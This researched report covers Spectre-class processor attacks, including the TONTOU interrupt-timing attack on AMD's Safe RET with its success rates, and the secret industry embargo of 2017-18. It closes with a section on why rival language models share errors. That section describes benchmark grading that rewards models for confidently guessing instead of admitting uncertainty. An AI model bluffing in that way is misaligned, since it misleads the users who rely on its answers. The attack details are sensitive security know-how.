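Some other failures were implementation mistakes. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) describes faulty microcode in two Intel designs that left some return predictions in place after IBPB should have cleared them. Intel could correct that without changing its approach. The failures in the table mostly came from a wrong belief about what an attacker could influence, so even a perfect implementation of the same defence would often have failed.

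Two university groups, VUSec in Amsterdam and ETH Zurich, found all six attacks in the table, so a year without new attacks may only mean that these few dozen researchers were studying something else.

### TONTOU

In August 2026, two researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented an attack at the Black Hat security conference that exploits an assumption common to many of these defences. Intel's chips clean or isolate the predictor when the processor enters the kernel, while AMD's Safe RET cleans it immediately before each return (The Hacker News, 2026). In both cases, some time passes before the processor uses the cleaned predictor. Trujillo and Yan's paper, *TONTOU*, names the attack after this gap, short for "time of neutralization to time of use".

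Linux lets any program set a timer with nanosecond precision. When the timer expires, the processor interrupts its current work, even in the kernel, to run a short piece of kernel code called an interrupt handler. If this happens inside the gap, the handler can spoil the predictor again before the kernel uses it.

The gap in Safe RET on a Zen 2 processor is two instructions long, or six bytes. To make interrupts land in it more often, Trujillo and Yan kept removing those instructions from the cache, so that the processor had to wait for them. With the system call they chose, about 2% of attempts placed an interrupt in the gap while the attacker also controlled the values needed for the leak. During the interrupt, they used the Inception attack to refill the return predictor, which Safe RET had just made safe.

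The complete attack ran on a Ryzen 7 4700G with Linux 6.14 and default protections. It found the kernel's randomised location in all ten attempts, taking a median of about nine minutes. It then read 4,096 bytes of random test data at an average of 5.47 bytes per second, with 91.97% accuracy. In a separate test, the attack located the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts, with an average running time of 18 minutes.

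If the 92% accuracy applies to each character separately, a single reading of a 100-character line would contain about eight errors on average and have about a 0.02% chance of being fully correct. An attacker could read the line several times and take the most common character at each position. If the errors were independent, five readings would give a fully correct line about 63% of the time and take about a minute and a half.

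The results for other processors are weaker. On a Zen 4 machine, interrupts landed in a chosen system call 99% of the time, but none caused the wrong prediction the attack needs. On two Intel processors, the handler changed the branch history enough to cause wrong predictions in 0.037% and 0.22% of trials. Those trials used test code that the researchers added to the kernel, with an artificially long gap. They did not build a complete attack on Intel. Such an attack would also need a suitable gadget at a place the kernel already jumps to.

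Trujillo and Yan told AMD and Intel about the attack on 5 February 2026. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026), published on 6 August, attributes the issue to the way Linux implements Safe RET and lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected. It reports demonstrations on Zen 1 and Zen 2, whereas the paper describes tests on Zen 2 and Zen 4. According to Clubic, a French technology site, Linux received a fix on the same day, written by an AMD engineer.

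In *TONTOU* (2026), Intel says that existing guidance covers the behaviour, that it has seen no real-world end-to-end attack on its processors, and that it plans no further guidance. Intel also paid the researchers a bounty. Trujillo and Yan object that the guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default settings do not stop them. Nobody has demonstrated a complete attack on Intel's chips, but Linux users who follow Intel's advice remain exposed to the wrong predictions.

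Repairing Intel's chips is also harder. On AMD chips, Safe RET can be changed to clean the return predictor again when an interrupt ends. On older Intel chips, clearing the branch history a second time could make the attack more reliable, because every interrupt would leave the history in the same known state. Trujillo and Yan expect a newer Intel instruction, a barrier for branch history, to work better on recent chips.

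Arm told the researchers that it does not actively protect against this kind of leakage. In a later statement published by The Hacker News, it said the behaviour would not let an attacker directly control where its processors' predictions lead.

A defence that cleans the predictor always leaves a gap, however short, between the cleaning and the predictor's next use. A processor that does not speculate at a given jump has no such gap. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors take this approach for indirect jumps in the kernel. Wiebing and Giuffrida found that these processors fetch the predicted code but do not run it. This gives up the speed that speculation would provide at those jumps.

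### Evidence of attacks outside the laboratory

There is no publicly confirmed case of criminals or spies stealing data with Spectre or Meltdown. By the start of February 2018, the German testing laboratory AV-TEST had collected 139 malicious-looking files related to the flaws. The security company Fortinet analysed most of an earlier batch and found that all the files it analysed were based on the researchers' published demonstration code.

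The most serious find was a working Spectre exploit for Linux, which the French researcher Julien Voisin discovered in 2021 on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. The exploit could read the file of password hashes on an unpatched machine, and it appeared to come from CANVAS, a commercial toolkit that companies buy to test their own security. The discovery shows that a working exploit existed outside universities, but not that anyone used it to steal data.

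Failing to find victims is weak evidence that there were none, because these attacks leave few traces. The processor discards the instructions that read the secret, so they appear in no record of what the program did. The attacker then times reads of its own memory, which any program may do, and does not need to change a file or crash the victim. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2020) calls such exploits "essentially silent to the User". Some attacks cause unusual numbers of cache misses or permission faults, which a monitoring program could count, but few owners collect these figures and many harmless programs produce similar ones. If investigators had a 1% chance of recognising each attack, there would be about a 60% chance that 50 attacks had all gone unnoticed.

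Still, such attacks are probably rare. The attacker must already be able to run code on the machine and must adapt the exploit to its processor and kernel, and the exploit leaks data slowly. Criminals who can run code on a machine usually have easier options, such as exploiting an unpatched software bug or using a stolen password. According to Clubic, a computer owner is far more likely to encounter ransomware than a TONTOU attack.

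This has led some owners to argue that the danger did not justify the slowdown from the fixes. Linux lets administrators turn the mitigations off, which may be reasonable for a server in a closed research cluster. Doing so is harder to defend for cloud companies, where Manion thought the danger was greatest.

If a cloud company needs 10,000 servers and the fixes slow them by 5%, it needs about 526 more to do the same work. At $3,000 per server, those cost about $1.6 million a year. If a successful attack would cost the company $50 million, the fixes pay for themselves when they lower the annual chance of one by at least 3.2 percentage points. Nobody knows how likely an attack would be without the fixes, because the fixes may be the reason there are no known victims. Most cloud companies have paid the cost, which suggests that they thought the risk was large enough, or that they feared losing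 customers without the fixes.

### Why makers and buyers underpay for hardware security

Hastings and Sethumadhavan argue that hardware security problems persist mainly because nobody who could fix them wants to pay for it. Buyers cannot judge how well a processor resists Spectre, so they will not pay extra for resistance. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about.

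Fixing Spectre also puts competing makers in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by acting selfishly although both would gain from cooperating. Suppose two makers each earn 10 if both accept slower chips to fix Spectre, and 8 if neither does. If only one fixes it, buyers prefer the faster chip, so the maker that fixes it earns 5 and its rival earns 12. Whatever the other maker does, each earns more by leaving the flaw alone.

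Memory chips are vulnerable to an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same row of memory so often that it changes data in neighbouring rows. JEDEC, an industry body whose members include memory makers and large buyers, wrote defences into its common standards. The first defence was inadequate, and JEDEC added a stronger one in 2020. Processor makers, by contrast, had no equivalent body that could require all of them to accept the same drawbacks.

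Hastings and Sethumadhavan attribute the quick repair of Meltdown to two unusual circumstances. Intel's main rival was unaffected, and the publicity meant that even buyers who did not understand the flaw knew which company's chips had it. Intel could lose sales by doing nothing, and it announced chips with a hardware fix within the year. Until then, operating system developers had to write software fixes and users' computers ran slower, though neither group had caused the flaw.

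If the argument is right, a flaw shared by all makers should get a slower and weaker response than one that puts a single maker at a disadvantage. The record since 2020 supports this only in part. Defences against variant 1, which affects every maker's chips, still depend mostly on software. But Intel, AMD and Arm have all built defences against variant 2 into their chips, and AMD has given up some speed to do so, which would be surprising in a strict prisoner's dilemma. The largest buyers of server processors are cloud companies with their own security researchers, who can judge defences and demand better ones. Laptop buyers lack this influence, but they benefit when makers use the same designs for laptops and servers.

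## What documents and testimony show about the secret joint response

The companies that developed the first fixes worked in secret for about seven months, and most of the public record of that work exists because the US Congress asked about it. In January 2018 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce wrote to Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft about the embargo, and it published their replies in February. The Senate's commerce committee wrote to 12 organisations and held a hearing on 11 July. In August, security staff from Google, Microsoft and Red Hat described the effort on a panel at the Black Hat conference. The panel's announcement, *Behind the Speculative Curtain* (Doerr, Linton and colleagues, 2018), promised details that the public had never heard.

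All of these witnesses had something to defend. The companies were answering legislators who suspected them of putting favoured customers ahead of the public. Art Manion, who gave the Senate its fullest assessment, worked for the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which the companies had left out of the effort. The dates the witnesses gave mostly agree, and are better evidence than their opinions of how well the process went.

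### From the first report to the leak

Project Zero, the Google team in which Horn worked, reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. It normally gives a company 90 days before it publishes, which would have ended on 30 August. The chipmakers needed longer, and Intel (2018) wrote in its reply to the House committee that Project Zero had extended the period after consulting the companies that were developing mitigations. Digital Trends reports two extensions, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January. The second gave the companies 222 days instead of the usual 90.

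Arm confirmed the flaws within days, and within ten days it informed its architecture partners, the companies that license its instruction set and design their own processors. Joyce Kim, Arm's chief marketing officer, told the Senate that Arm could not know whether those processors were vulnerable, so the partners had to check for themselves (Kim, 2018, *Testimony of Joyce Kim*). Companies that use finished Arm designs were not told until January 2018. Arm saw no need to involve them earlier because it already knew which of its own designs were vulnerable and would supply the mitigations.

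Google's incident response team learned late about the flaw, even though a Google employee, Horn, had found it. Project Zero treats Google like any other company and expected the chipmakers to pass the news on, while the chipmakers assumed that Horn had already told his colleagues. Matt Linton, a member of the response team, said on the Black Hat panel that the team heard in mid-July, 45 days after the first report, according to TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018).

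The joint response did not cover web browsers until late October, when Microsoft told the other companies that it had built a working browser attack. For almost five months, the companies had left out the programs through which ordinary users are most likely to run a stranger's code.

Red Hat, one of the largest distributors of Linux, received official notice of the flaws at the end of November. FreeBSD, a free operating system that many servers use, learned of them in late December and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The developers of OpenBSD, a related system known for its emphasis on security, received no advance notice. Smaller hosting companies such as Scaleway and Packet also received none, and they shared information with one another in the days after publication.

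| Who | When they learned | Notice before 3 January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June 2017 | 216 days |
| Companies that design their own Arm processors | By 11 June | At least 206 days |
| Google's incident response team | Mid-July | About 170 days |
| Browser teams | Late October | About 10 weeks |
| Red Hat | End of November | About 5 weeks |
| FreeBSD | Late December | A week or two |
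| Companies that use finished Arm designs | January 2018 | 2 days at most |
| US-CERT (the US government's computer emergency team) and CERT/CC | 3 January 2018 | None |

Intel wrote in its letter that it approached computer makers and cloud companies once the mitigations were far enough along to test, and that it gave them only what they needed to install the fixes. The letter does not give the dates when Intel informed them.

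The fixes exposed the secret because Linux developers discuss proposed changes on public mailing lists, where anyone could see that they were changing the kernel. Work on the KAISER patch had given the Graz group the clue that led it to Meltdown. Manion dates the first public information to November. The technology site The Register broke the story on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days ahead of schedule.

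According to the panel's announcement, the change of date cut the notice from seven days to less than 24 hours. Red Hat's representative, Christopher Robinson, recalled that the company had to hurry its patches out. Intel maintained that significant mitigations were already in place by then. The House committee broadly accepted this, writing in a letter to the companies that the change of date did not seem to have hurt the response much (quoted in AppleInsider, 2018).

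Preparation was uneven. According to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*, Microsoft had warned several antivirus companies in advance because its update changed how Windows uses memory. Some antivirus products stopped working anyway.

### How competitors worked together

For the first five months, the software companies dealt mainly with the chipmakers and hardly at all with each other. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called this a hub-and-spoke system. Robinson said that chipmakers did not talk to each other often either, and disliked sharing information. Linton said of the early months that "we were all afraid to talk to one another".

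This arrangement helps explain why Google's own team and the browser developers learned of the flaws so late. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, complained in August 2018 that Intel had also briefed the Linux distributors separately and had not let them talk to one another, although they were all fixing the same kernel.

In early November, representatives of the chipmakers, the researchers and a few software companies met in person. Lawyers first had to agree on terms to protect each company's proprietary information, according to SC Magazine (2018), and the participants had to get over their distrust of each other. Doerr thought cooperation increased about tenfold after the meeting. He singled out Paul Turner of Google, who explained his retpoline defence to Microsoft and the others. Doerr said he was amazed that anyone would share a mitigation with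 a competitor.

Hastings and Sethumadhavan's prisoner's dilemma would suggest less generosity, but retpoline differs from the slower chips in their argument. Google needed it for its own servers anyway, so the company lost little by giving it away. Rival firms may therefore share software defences readily but still hesitate over expensive changes to hardware.

The accounts differ on how well the chipmakers cooperated. Manion praised Intel, AMD and Arm for working together on security although they compete, whereas Robinson remembered that suppliers had to negotiate before they would speak to each other. Robinson was closer to the work, but he joined for only the last five weeks of it and had reason to resent the delay. Both men may be right, since the chipmakers cooperated more at the end than at the beginning.

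Robinson also had to press for other commercial Linux vendors to be included, and their engineers then helped develop the fixes as soon as they could. The companies' own rule was to include those who could help, so the original list was too short even by that rule.

### Who chose the members

Linton said that the chipmakers "owned the embargo" and decided whom to inform. Intel, in its letter, attributed the embargo date to Project Zero. The two accounts are consistent if Project Zero set the date and each chipmaker chose which of its own customers to inform. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018) supports this reading, reporting that the other companies said Project Zero set the embargo after consulting the companies affected.

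On this reading, nobody had the job of looking after everyone else. techpartner.news' *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, let the chipmakers decide whether to inform governments. Google also told the committee that it does not assess the risks of flaws in other companies' products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* (2018). The software companies pointed to the chipmakers.

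The panellists described whom they would include. Linton listed people who maintain operating systems or virtual-machine software, chip designers, and developers of kernel drivers that deal with speculation. Robinson would admit anyone who could add value, though not everyone would need the full details. Both rules select people who write fixes. A hospital that has to install a fix on 3,000 computers without interrupting surgery, or a small cloud company with customers to reassure, would not qualify under Linton's rule and probably not under Robinson's.

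### Whether Intel told Chinese customers first

On 28 January 2018, the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo, about Spectre and Meltdown before it told the US government. In February, the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) repeated the claim in letters to the companies, referring to "a handful of Chinese customers". It asked each company to list every government agency and outside company it had contacted before publication.

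In its letter, Intel confirmed that some computer makers and cloud companies, which it did not name, learned of the flaws before publication, and that US-CERT learned of them from the publication itself. Intel then spoke to the agency on 3 and 5 January.

The strength of the evidence varies by company. Lenovo is the best documented, because a Lenovo employee stood up at the Black Hat panel and said he was one of those contacted. Alibaba's inclusion rests on the newspaper's report. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* (2018) reports that Senator Thune, the Republican who chaired the committee, announced that the committee had confirmed that a third Chinese company, Huawei, received advance notice. He did not say that Intel had notified Huawei. Huawei's chip subsidiary held a licence to design its own Arm processors, so the notice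 may have come from Arm in June 2017, but Kim did not name the partners Arm had informed.

Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, made a stronger complaint. Bay News 9 (2018) quotes him as saying that Intel had been notifying customers, some of them Chinese, for seven months before it told the public or the government. Intel had known for seven months, but according to its letter, it notified customers after the mitigations had taken shape, so customers probably learned of the flaws less than seven months before the government did.

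PubKGroup repeats a further claim, that the Chinese government almost certainly learned of the flaws from these companies. No public evidence shows this, and the claim is only an inference from the companies' ties to Beijing. The Lenovo employee said that only about a dozen people at the company knew, that all of them worked in the United States, and that they told the Chinese government nothing, but he had a strong incentive to say so. The lack of known attacks does not settle the matter either, because Spectre and Meltdown attacks leave few traces.

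Thune himself said that Huawei's inclusion was perhaps necessary. Lenovo sells many computers in the United States, and each maker has to adapt a microcode update to its own machines. If Intel had excluded Lenovo because of its nationality, American owners of Lenovo laptops would have waited longer for protection. The stronger part of the complaint is that the government was not told, since informing Lenovo did not prevent anyone from also informing the Department of Homeland Security.

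### Whether only IBM had warned the government

Thune also told the hearing that IBM was the only company that reported contacting the US government before 3 January. The other documents are consistent with this. According to SecurityWeek's summary, none of the seven companies that answered the House had notified US-CERT or CERT/CC. Kim wrote that Arm had no contact with the government before publication.

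According to one conflicting report (MeriTalk, 2018), Kim told the hearing that Arm did notify the government in advance. Her written statement says this only of variant 4, which became public in May 2018, and the reporter probably confused it with the earlier variants. Thune's claim still depends on what IBM and the others chose to report, and it covers only the organisations his committee wrote to. If IBM gave a warning, it was not widely shared, because CERT/CC works closely with the Department of Homeland Security and heard nothing.

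The companies gave several reasons for not telling governments sooner. Intel wrote that it had planned to brief them before 9 January but that the flaws leaked first. According to Reuters' *Intel delayed in informing U.S. officials about chip flaws until made public* (2018), Intel also saw no need to share the flaws because no hackers had exploited them. Linton said the government could have done nothing to help. Kim, answering questions at the hearing, called the flaws an unprecedented event.

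The leak can explain only part of the delay. Intel had known about the flaws for 216 days when the story broke, and its own plan left at most six more days to brief governments. Manion notes that a Microsoft programme gives qualifying governments notice of new flaws five days before publication. With publication set for 9 January, that notice would have gone out on 4 January, a day after the flaws became public. A leak can easily wipe out such short notice, which gives governments little time to prepare even when the embargo holds.

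### The argument for secrecy

A power company that learned of Meltdown in September 2017 could have done almost nothing about it, because no update existed. Intel based its main argument on this. It wrote that telling such companies would not have produced mitigations any sooner and would have raised the risk that attackers learned of the flaws while everyone was still exposed. Intel had also considered industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. Most of them run only their built-in program, so an attacker has no easy way to get code onto them.

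Intel added that nothing indicated that anyone had exploited the flaws. This is the weakest part of its case, because Kim acknowledged that Arm had no way to detect whether anyone had.

The companies also said that they had followed accepted practice, and Intel cited the international standard ISO 29147 and CERT/CC's guide to coordinated disclosure. Manion, whose team wrote the guide, agreed that the companies had followed current practice but added that the guidance already allows for informing governments earlier. A company can therefore follow the guidance and still choose badly among the options it allows.

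The outcome partly supports the companies' approach. When the flaws became public, large software and service companies applied updates that protected many users at once, and Manion called the process "reasonably successful" overall. A small group working in secret can protect many people if its members run the largest clouds and send automatic updates to most of the world's computers.

Doerr was surprised that the secret held for over six months with thousands of people working on the response. He argued that every additional person makes a leak more likely, and Manion agrees. How much more likely depends on how many people are added. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people knew of the flaws and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting the secret out during the embargo. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18.1%. Adding 50 officials would raise it to about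 18.5%. The risk of a leak is therefore a strong reason not to tell every hospital and bank, but a weak reason not to tell a few dozen people whose work is to warn them.

Officials may guard a secret flaw less carefully than engineers do, or a government might use it for spying instead of defence. Manion says he knows of no early disclosure caused by US-CERT or its sister teams at the Department of Homeland Security. He does know of a few caused by organisations that CERT/CC had notified privately, out of tens of thousands of cases in 30 years. His account is evidence about leaks, but not about whether an agency quietly kept a flaw for its own use.

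### The argument that defenders were unprepared

Thune replied to the companies that developing a patch is only part of the work, because somebody also has to test and install it. He and Greg Walden, who chaired the House committee, later wrote to CERT/CC that late notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the risk. Their letter appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018). Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) reports that the House committee had asked in January why affected sectors such as health care were left out.

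The faulty patches of early 2018 strengthen this argument. Besides the failures at Intel and Microsoft, Manion lists Lenovo machines that could stop working under SUSE Linux, Dell systems that behaved unpredictably, and a program for secure remote access that would no longer connect. He attributes these side effects to the technical difficulty of the flaws and, in some cases, to a lack of time. A wider group of testers would probably have caught some of these faults, because such faults appear only on particular combinations of hardware and software.

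Manion thought that operators of industrial systems should not install such updates without significant testing. He and Intel therefore agree that these systems could not simply have installed the patches on the first day. Intel saw little risk and so little need for warning, but Manion thought the people responsible for such systems should have had time to prepare accurate advice.

The surprise also led organisations to waste effort. Manion testified that many of them spent January trying to understand flaws that posed little immediate danger to them, which took attention away from more pressing problems. Robinson gave similar testimony from the vendors' side. Red Hat had rated Spectre and Meltdown "important", one step below its highest rating, and he said that every year it patches flaws he considers much more dangerous.

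Secrecy also protected users less as public clues accumulated. The Cyberus and Graz groups found Meltdown from such clues, and a hostile intelligence service could have done the same.

This does not show that the companies should have published sooner. When Project Zero's original 90 days ended on 30 August 2017, KPTI was not ready and the companies had not yet met to discuss retpoline. Publishing then would have let criminals and spies start building attacks when hardly anyone had a defence. Nobody can know what attackers would have done with that time. The leak that brought publication forward by six days is the closest comparison, but a poor one, because the main mitigations were nearly finished by January.

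The reasonable dispute is over whether the companies should have privately told a somewhat larger group earlier. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) quotes Manion calling the delay before the Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws "probably too long", and reports that he was "stumped" about why nobody had told the department. In his written statement he judged that the companies had put too much weight on preventing an early leak. He estimated that a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case of this size, which is a reason to have more people ready for when it broke. CERT/CC would have benefited from earlier notice, so Manion had an interest in the question, but his view is also more favourable to the companies than one would expect from somebody they had excluded.

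### Why disclosure among many companies is unsolved

When one researcher finds a flaw in one company's product, the established process is for the researcher to report it privately, the company to fix it, and both to publish on an agreed date. Manion calls this largely a solved problem, but he told the Senate that coordinated disclosure "remains unsolved" when many companies are involved.

He suggests that notice should follow the supply chain. A coordinator would first inform the companies that created the flawed component, here the chipmakers, then those who build directly on it, such as operating system developers, and in rare cases large service providers and the teams that protect critical infrastructure. He would have included more vendors and other organisations than the chipmakers did, and accepted a higher risk of a leak.

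Some flaws require one company to write a fix that many others pass on to their users, while others require many companies to each repair their own product. Spectre and Meltdown required both. Intel's microcode had to pass through computer makers, while Microsoft, Apple and the Linux developers each had to change their own kernels.

A joint response is hard to make fair to everyone. A company that finishes its fix early wants to publish, but publishing exposes the customers of companies that have not finished. If a company's policy allows only short embargoes, a coordinator may tell it last, or not at all, because it might publish too soon. An open-source project that believes in publishing quickly may therefore get no early warning, and Manion thought something like this may have happened with Spectre and Meltdown.

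In his experience, cases with many parties need shorter embargoes, because the parties work at different speeds and more people can leak. The chipmakers argued that having many parties called for a long embargo, because there was more to repair. Kocher, who had reported Spectre himself, described a confused process in which some companies knew what was happening and others did not. Each company also dealt with its customers and the press differently. Kocher's account appears in the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*, from a meeting in October 2018.

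Kocher also explained why an embargo could not have lasted until the flaw was gone. An ordinary flaw can be patched in a few months, but a flaw in processor design remains until makers redesign their chips and the new ones replace the old. He thought vulnerable designs might still be in production up to 30 years later. An embargo on a shared design flaw can therefore only give time to prepare mitigations, and somebody has to decide when they are good enough to end the embargo.

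Deciding which governments to inform is harder, because governments are both customers and regulators, and a company that informs the United States must explain why it did not inform Germany or China. Sri Sridharan, who directed the Florida Center for Cybersecurity, asked the senators which agency the researchers should have contacted. He named Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the military as candidates, with no clear procedure for choosing among them. Excerpts from his testimony appear in webdevsketch's *Hearing "Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities"* (2018).

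Manion doubted that a single worldwide coordinator could handle every case. CERT/CC already shares information informally with counterparts in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands, and he suggested making that network more formal. Another option was for national response teams to agree to respect embargoes, but companies might not trust a group of governments with their secrets, so he also mentioned independent non-profit or commercial coordinators.

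Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator, wanted to consider requiring the government's suppliers to notify Homeland Security promptly. Thune preferred to let the industry change without a law. After the hearing, a law firm's summary, Wiley Connect's *Senate Committee Probes Vulnerability Disclosure, Eyes Supply Chain Risk* (2018), described legislation as "far from imminent".

### Embargoes since 2018

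The companies changed their behaviour, at least at first. Before variant 4 became public in May 2018, Arm sent its chief architect to Washington to brief Homeland Security. It also gave affected users of its finished designs about a month's notice, compared with two days at most in January. Thune said several companies had notified the government more than a month ahead. Two congressional committees were scrutinising the companies at the time, so this is weak evidence of a lasting habit.

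In 2019, the Linux developers wrote a separate procedure for embargoed hardware flaws. They aim to publish fixes for ordinary security bugs within about a week, which is far too short for a flaw in hardware. Under the hardware procedure, a small team receives the report and sets up an encrypted mailing list for each case. The team is not a legal body and cannot sign non-disclosure agreements, so its members pledge to keep the information confidential. The company reporting the flaw is expected to list everyone else who knows about it, so that engineers at rival firms can talk to each other directly. This rule addresses the problem that Kroah-Hartman and Robinson had described in 2018.

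The embargoes have not become reliably shorter. The table includes Downfall, a leak on Intel chips through an instruction that collects scattered data from memory.

| Flaw | Report to the maker | Publication | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown | 1 June 2017 | 3 January 2018 | 216 days |
| Downfall | 24 August 2022 | 8 August 2023 | 349 days |
| Branch Privilege Injection | September 2024 | May 2025 | About 8 months |
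| TONTOU | 5 February 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 182 days |

Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and they were easier to coordinate than Spectre and Meltdown. Downfall and Branch Privilege Injection concerned Intel alone, and the complete TONTOU attack worked only on AMD chips, so fewer companies had to agree on a date. Yet Downfall stayed secret for over four months longer than Spectre and Meltdown, so the number of parties evidently does not determine the length of an embargo. The time a maker needs to write and test new microcode may matter more, and makers also have little reason to hurry when no rival or customer knows about the flaw.

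Linux developers can now prepare a repair without revealing the flaw. The TONTOU fix appeared only on the day of publication, whereas the KAISER patch had been public for months. But fewer people see the code before it goes into use. Safe RET, the defence that TONTOU defeated, was also prepared privately. It entered Linux in August 2023, about two and a half years before Trujillo and Yan reported the gap to AMD.

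## What experiments show about flaws shared by rival AI developers' models

Rival AI developers, like rival processor makers, rely on much the same technique. Researchers have measured hundreds of models and found that rival developers' models make many of the same mistakes. The shared training method is one possible explanation, but experiments have only begun to separate it from the others.

### How developers train a language model

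A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. In pretraining, the first of two main stages in building one, developers adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts a very large collection of text well. Much of this text comes from the public internet, so rival developers' collections overlap.

In post-training, developers turn this base model into a useful assistant. One method is tuning by feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Developers increasingly have another language model compare the answers, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes. Another method is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The model attempts many tasks,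 and training makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely.

Developers can still choose different training text, raters and tasks, and they keep many of these choices secret. For *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues could look up the size and basic design of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but often could not find these details for proprietary models. Researchers therefore have to infer the causes of a shared flaw mostly from the models' outputs.

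| Possible cause | How it would create a shared flaw | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Same method | Any model trained this way acquires the flaw | The same kind of failure everywhere, but not always the same wrong answer |
| Same data | The models learned from the same misleading or incomplete text | The same particular wrong answers |
| Training on another model's output | A developer uses a rival model's answers as examples and copies their errors | Very close agreement between particular models |
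| Same supplier | Several developers buy data, tasks or testing from one company | Failures limited to that company's customers |

### Why fitting text produces false statements

The clearest argument that a shared training method is a cause of shared flaws is mathematical. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a well-fitted base model will state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

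The main example is birthdays. No pattern links a person's name to a date, so a model can reliably give a birthday only if it appeared in the training text. But that text contains many sentences that state birthdays, and a model that fits the text well will produce such sentences, including for people whose birthdays were not in the text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would fit the text badly.

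The proof turns the language model into a classifier, a program that sorts statements into valid and false. The classifier gets a mixture of half valid statements and half random false ones, and calls a statement valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that

false statements by the model ≥ 2 × mistakes by the classifier − V/E − δ

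V is the number of valid statements, and both error rates are fractions. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of the text.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the model's training data, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date false. It is wrong on the valid half of the mixture, so its error rate is 0.5. If δ is zero, the formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess among 365 dates is wrong.

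Pretraining keeps δ small because it adjusts the model to fit the text better. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much total probability, scaling those probabilities down would improve the fit.

The theory also gives a rough minimum for the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others the text left out.

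None of this depends on which company trains the model or on the model's internal design, and it doesn't require different models to state the same falsehood. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. A flaw in the training method would produce this pattern without any copying or common source.

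The proof has limits. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defined a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then be hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version distinguishes valid statements from false ones, but assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Real text contains errors, which a model can repeat, so the actual error rate is likely to be higher than the proven minimum.

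The minimum also applies only to well-calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could in principle move a language model towards that behaviour.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training falls short partly because of how developers test their models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

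Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 four-option questions. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 400 and scores 600. The other guesses, gets about 100 more right, and scores about 700. A developer that trained its model to be honest about uncertainty would fall behind on the leaderboard.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and basing the penalty for wrong answers on that threshold. If the model should be 90% confident, it would lose nine points for a wrong answer. A model that is 50% sure would then expect 0.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −4 points from answering, and would do better to abstain.

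The researchers argue from incentives and do not measure how many falsehoods the grading causes. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in an explanation that puts much of the responsibility on benchmarks. But if they are right, the industry could remove part of this shared flaw by changing its tests, without changing how it trains models.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

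Kim and colleagues used results from two public leaderboards to count how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had chosen the same wrong answer. Counting only errors leaves out the agreement between good models that comes from both being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
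| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict in every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and in 97.5% of pairs on Helm. More accurate models agreed more often. The regression results imply that two models of average accuracy on Helm, from different companies, choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%.

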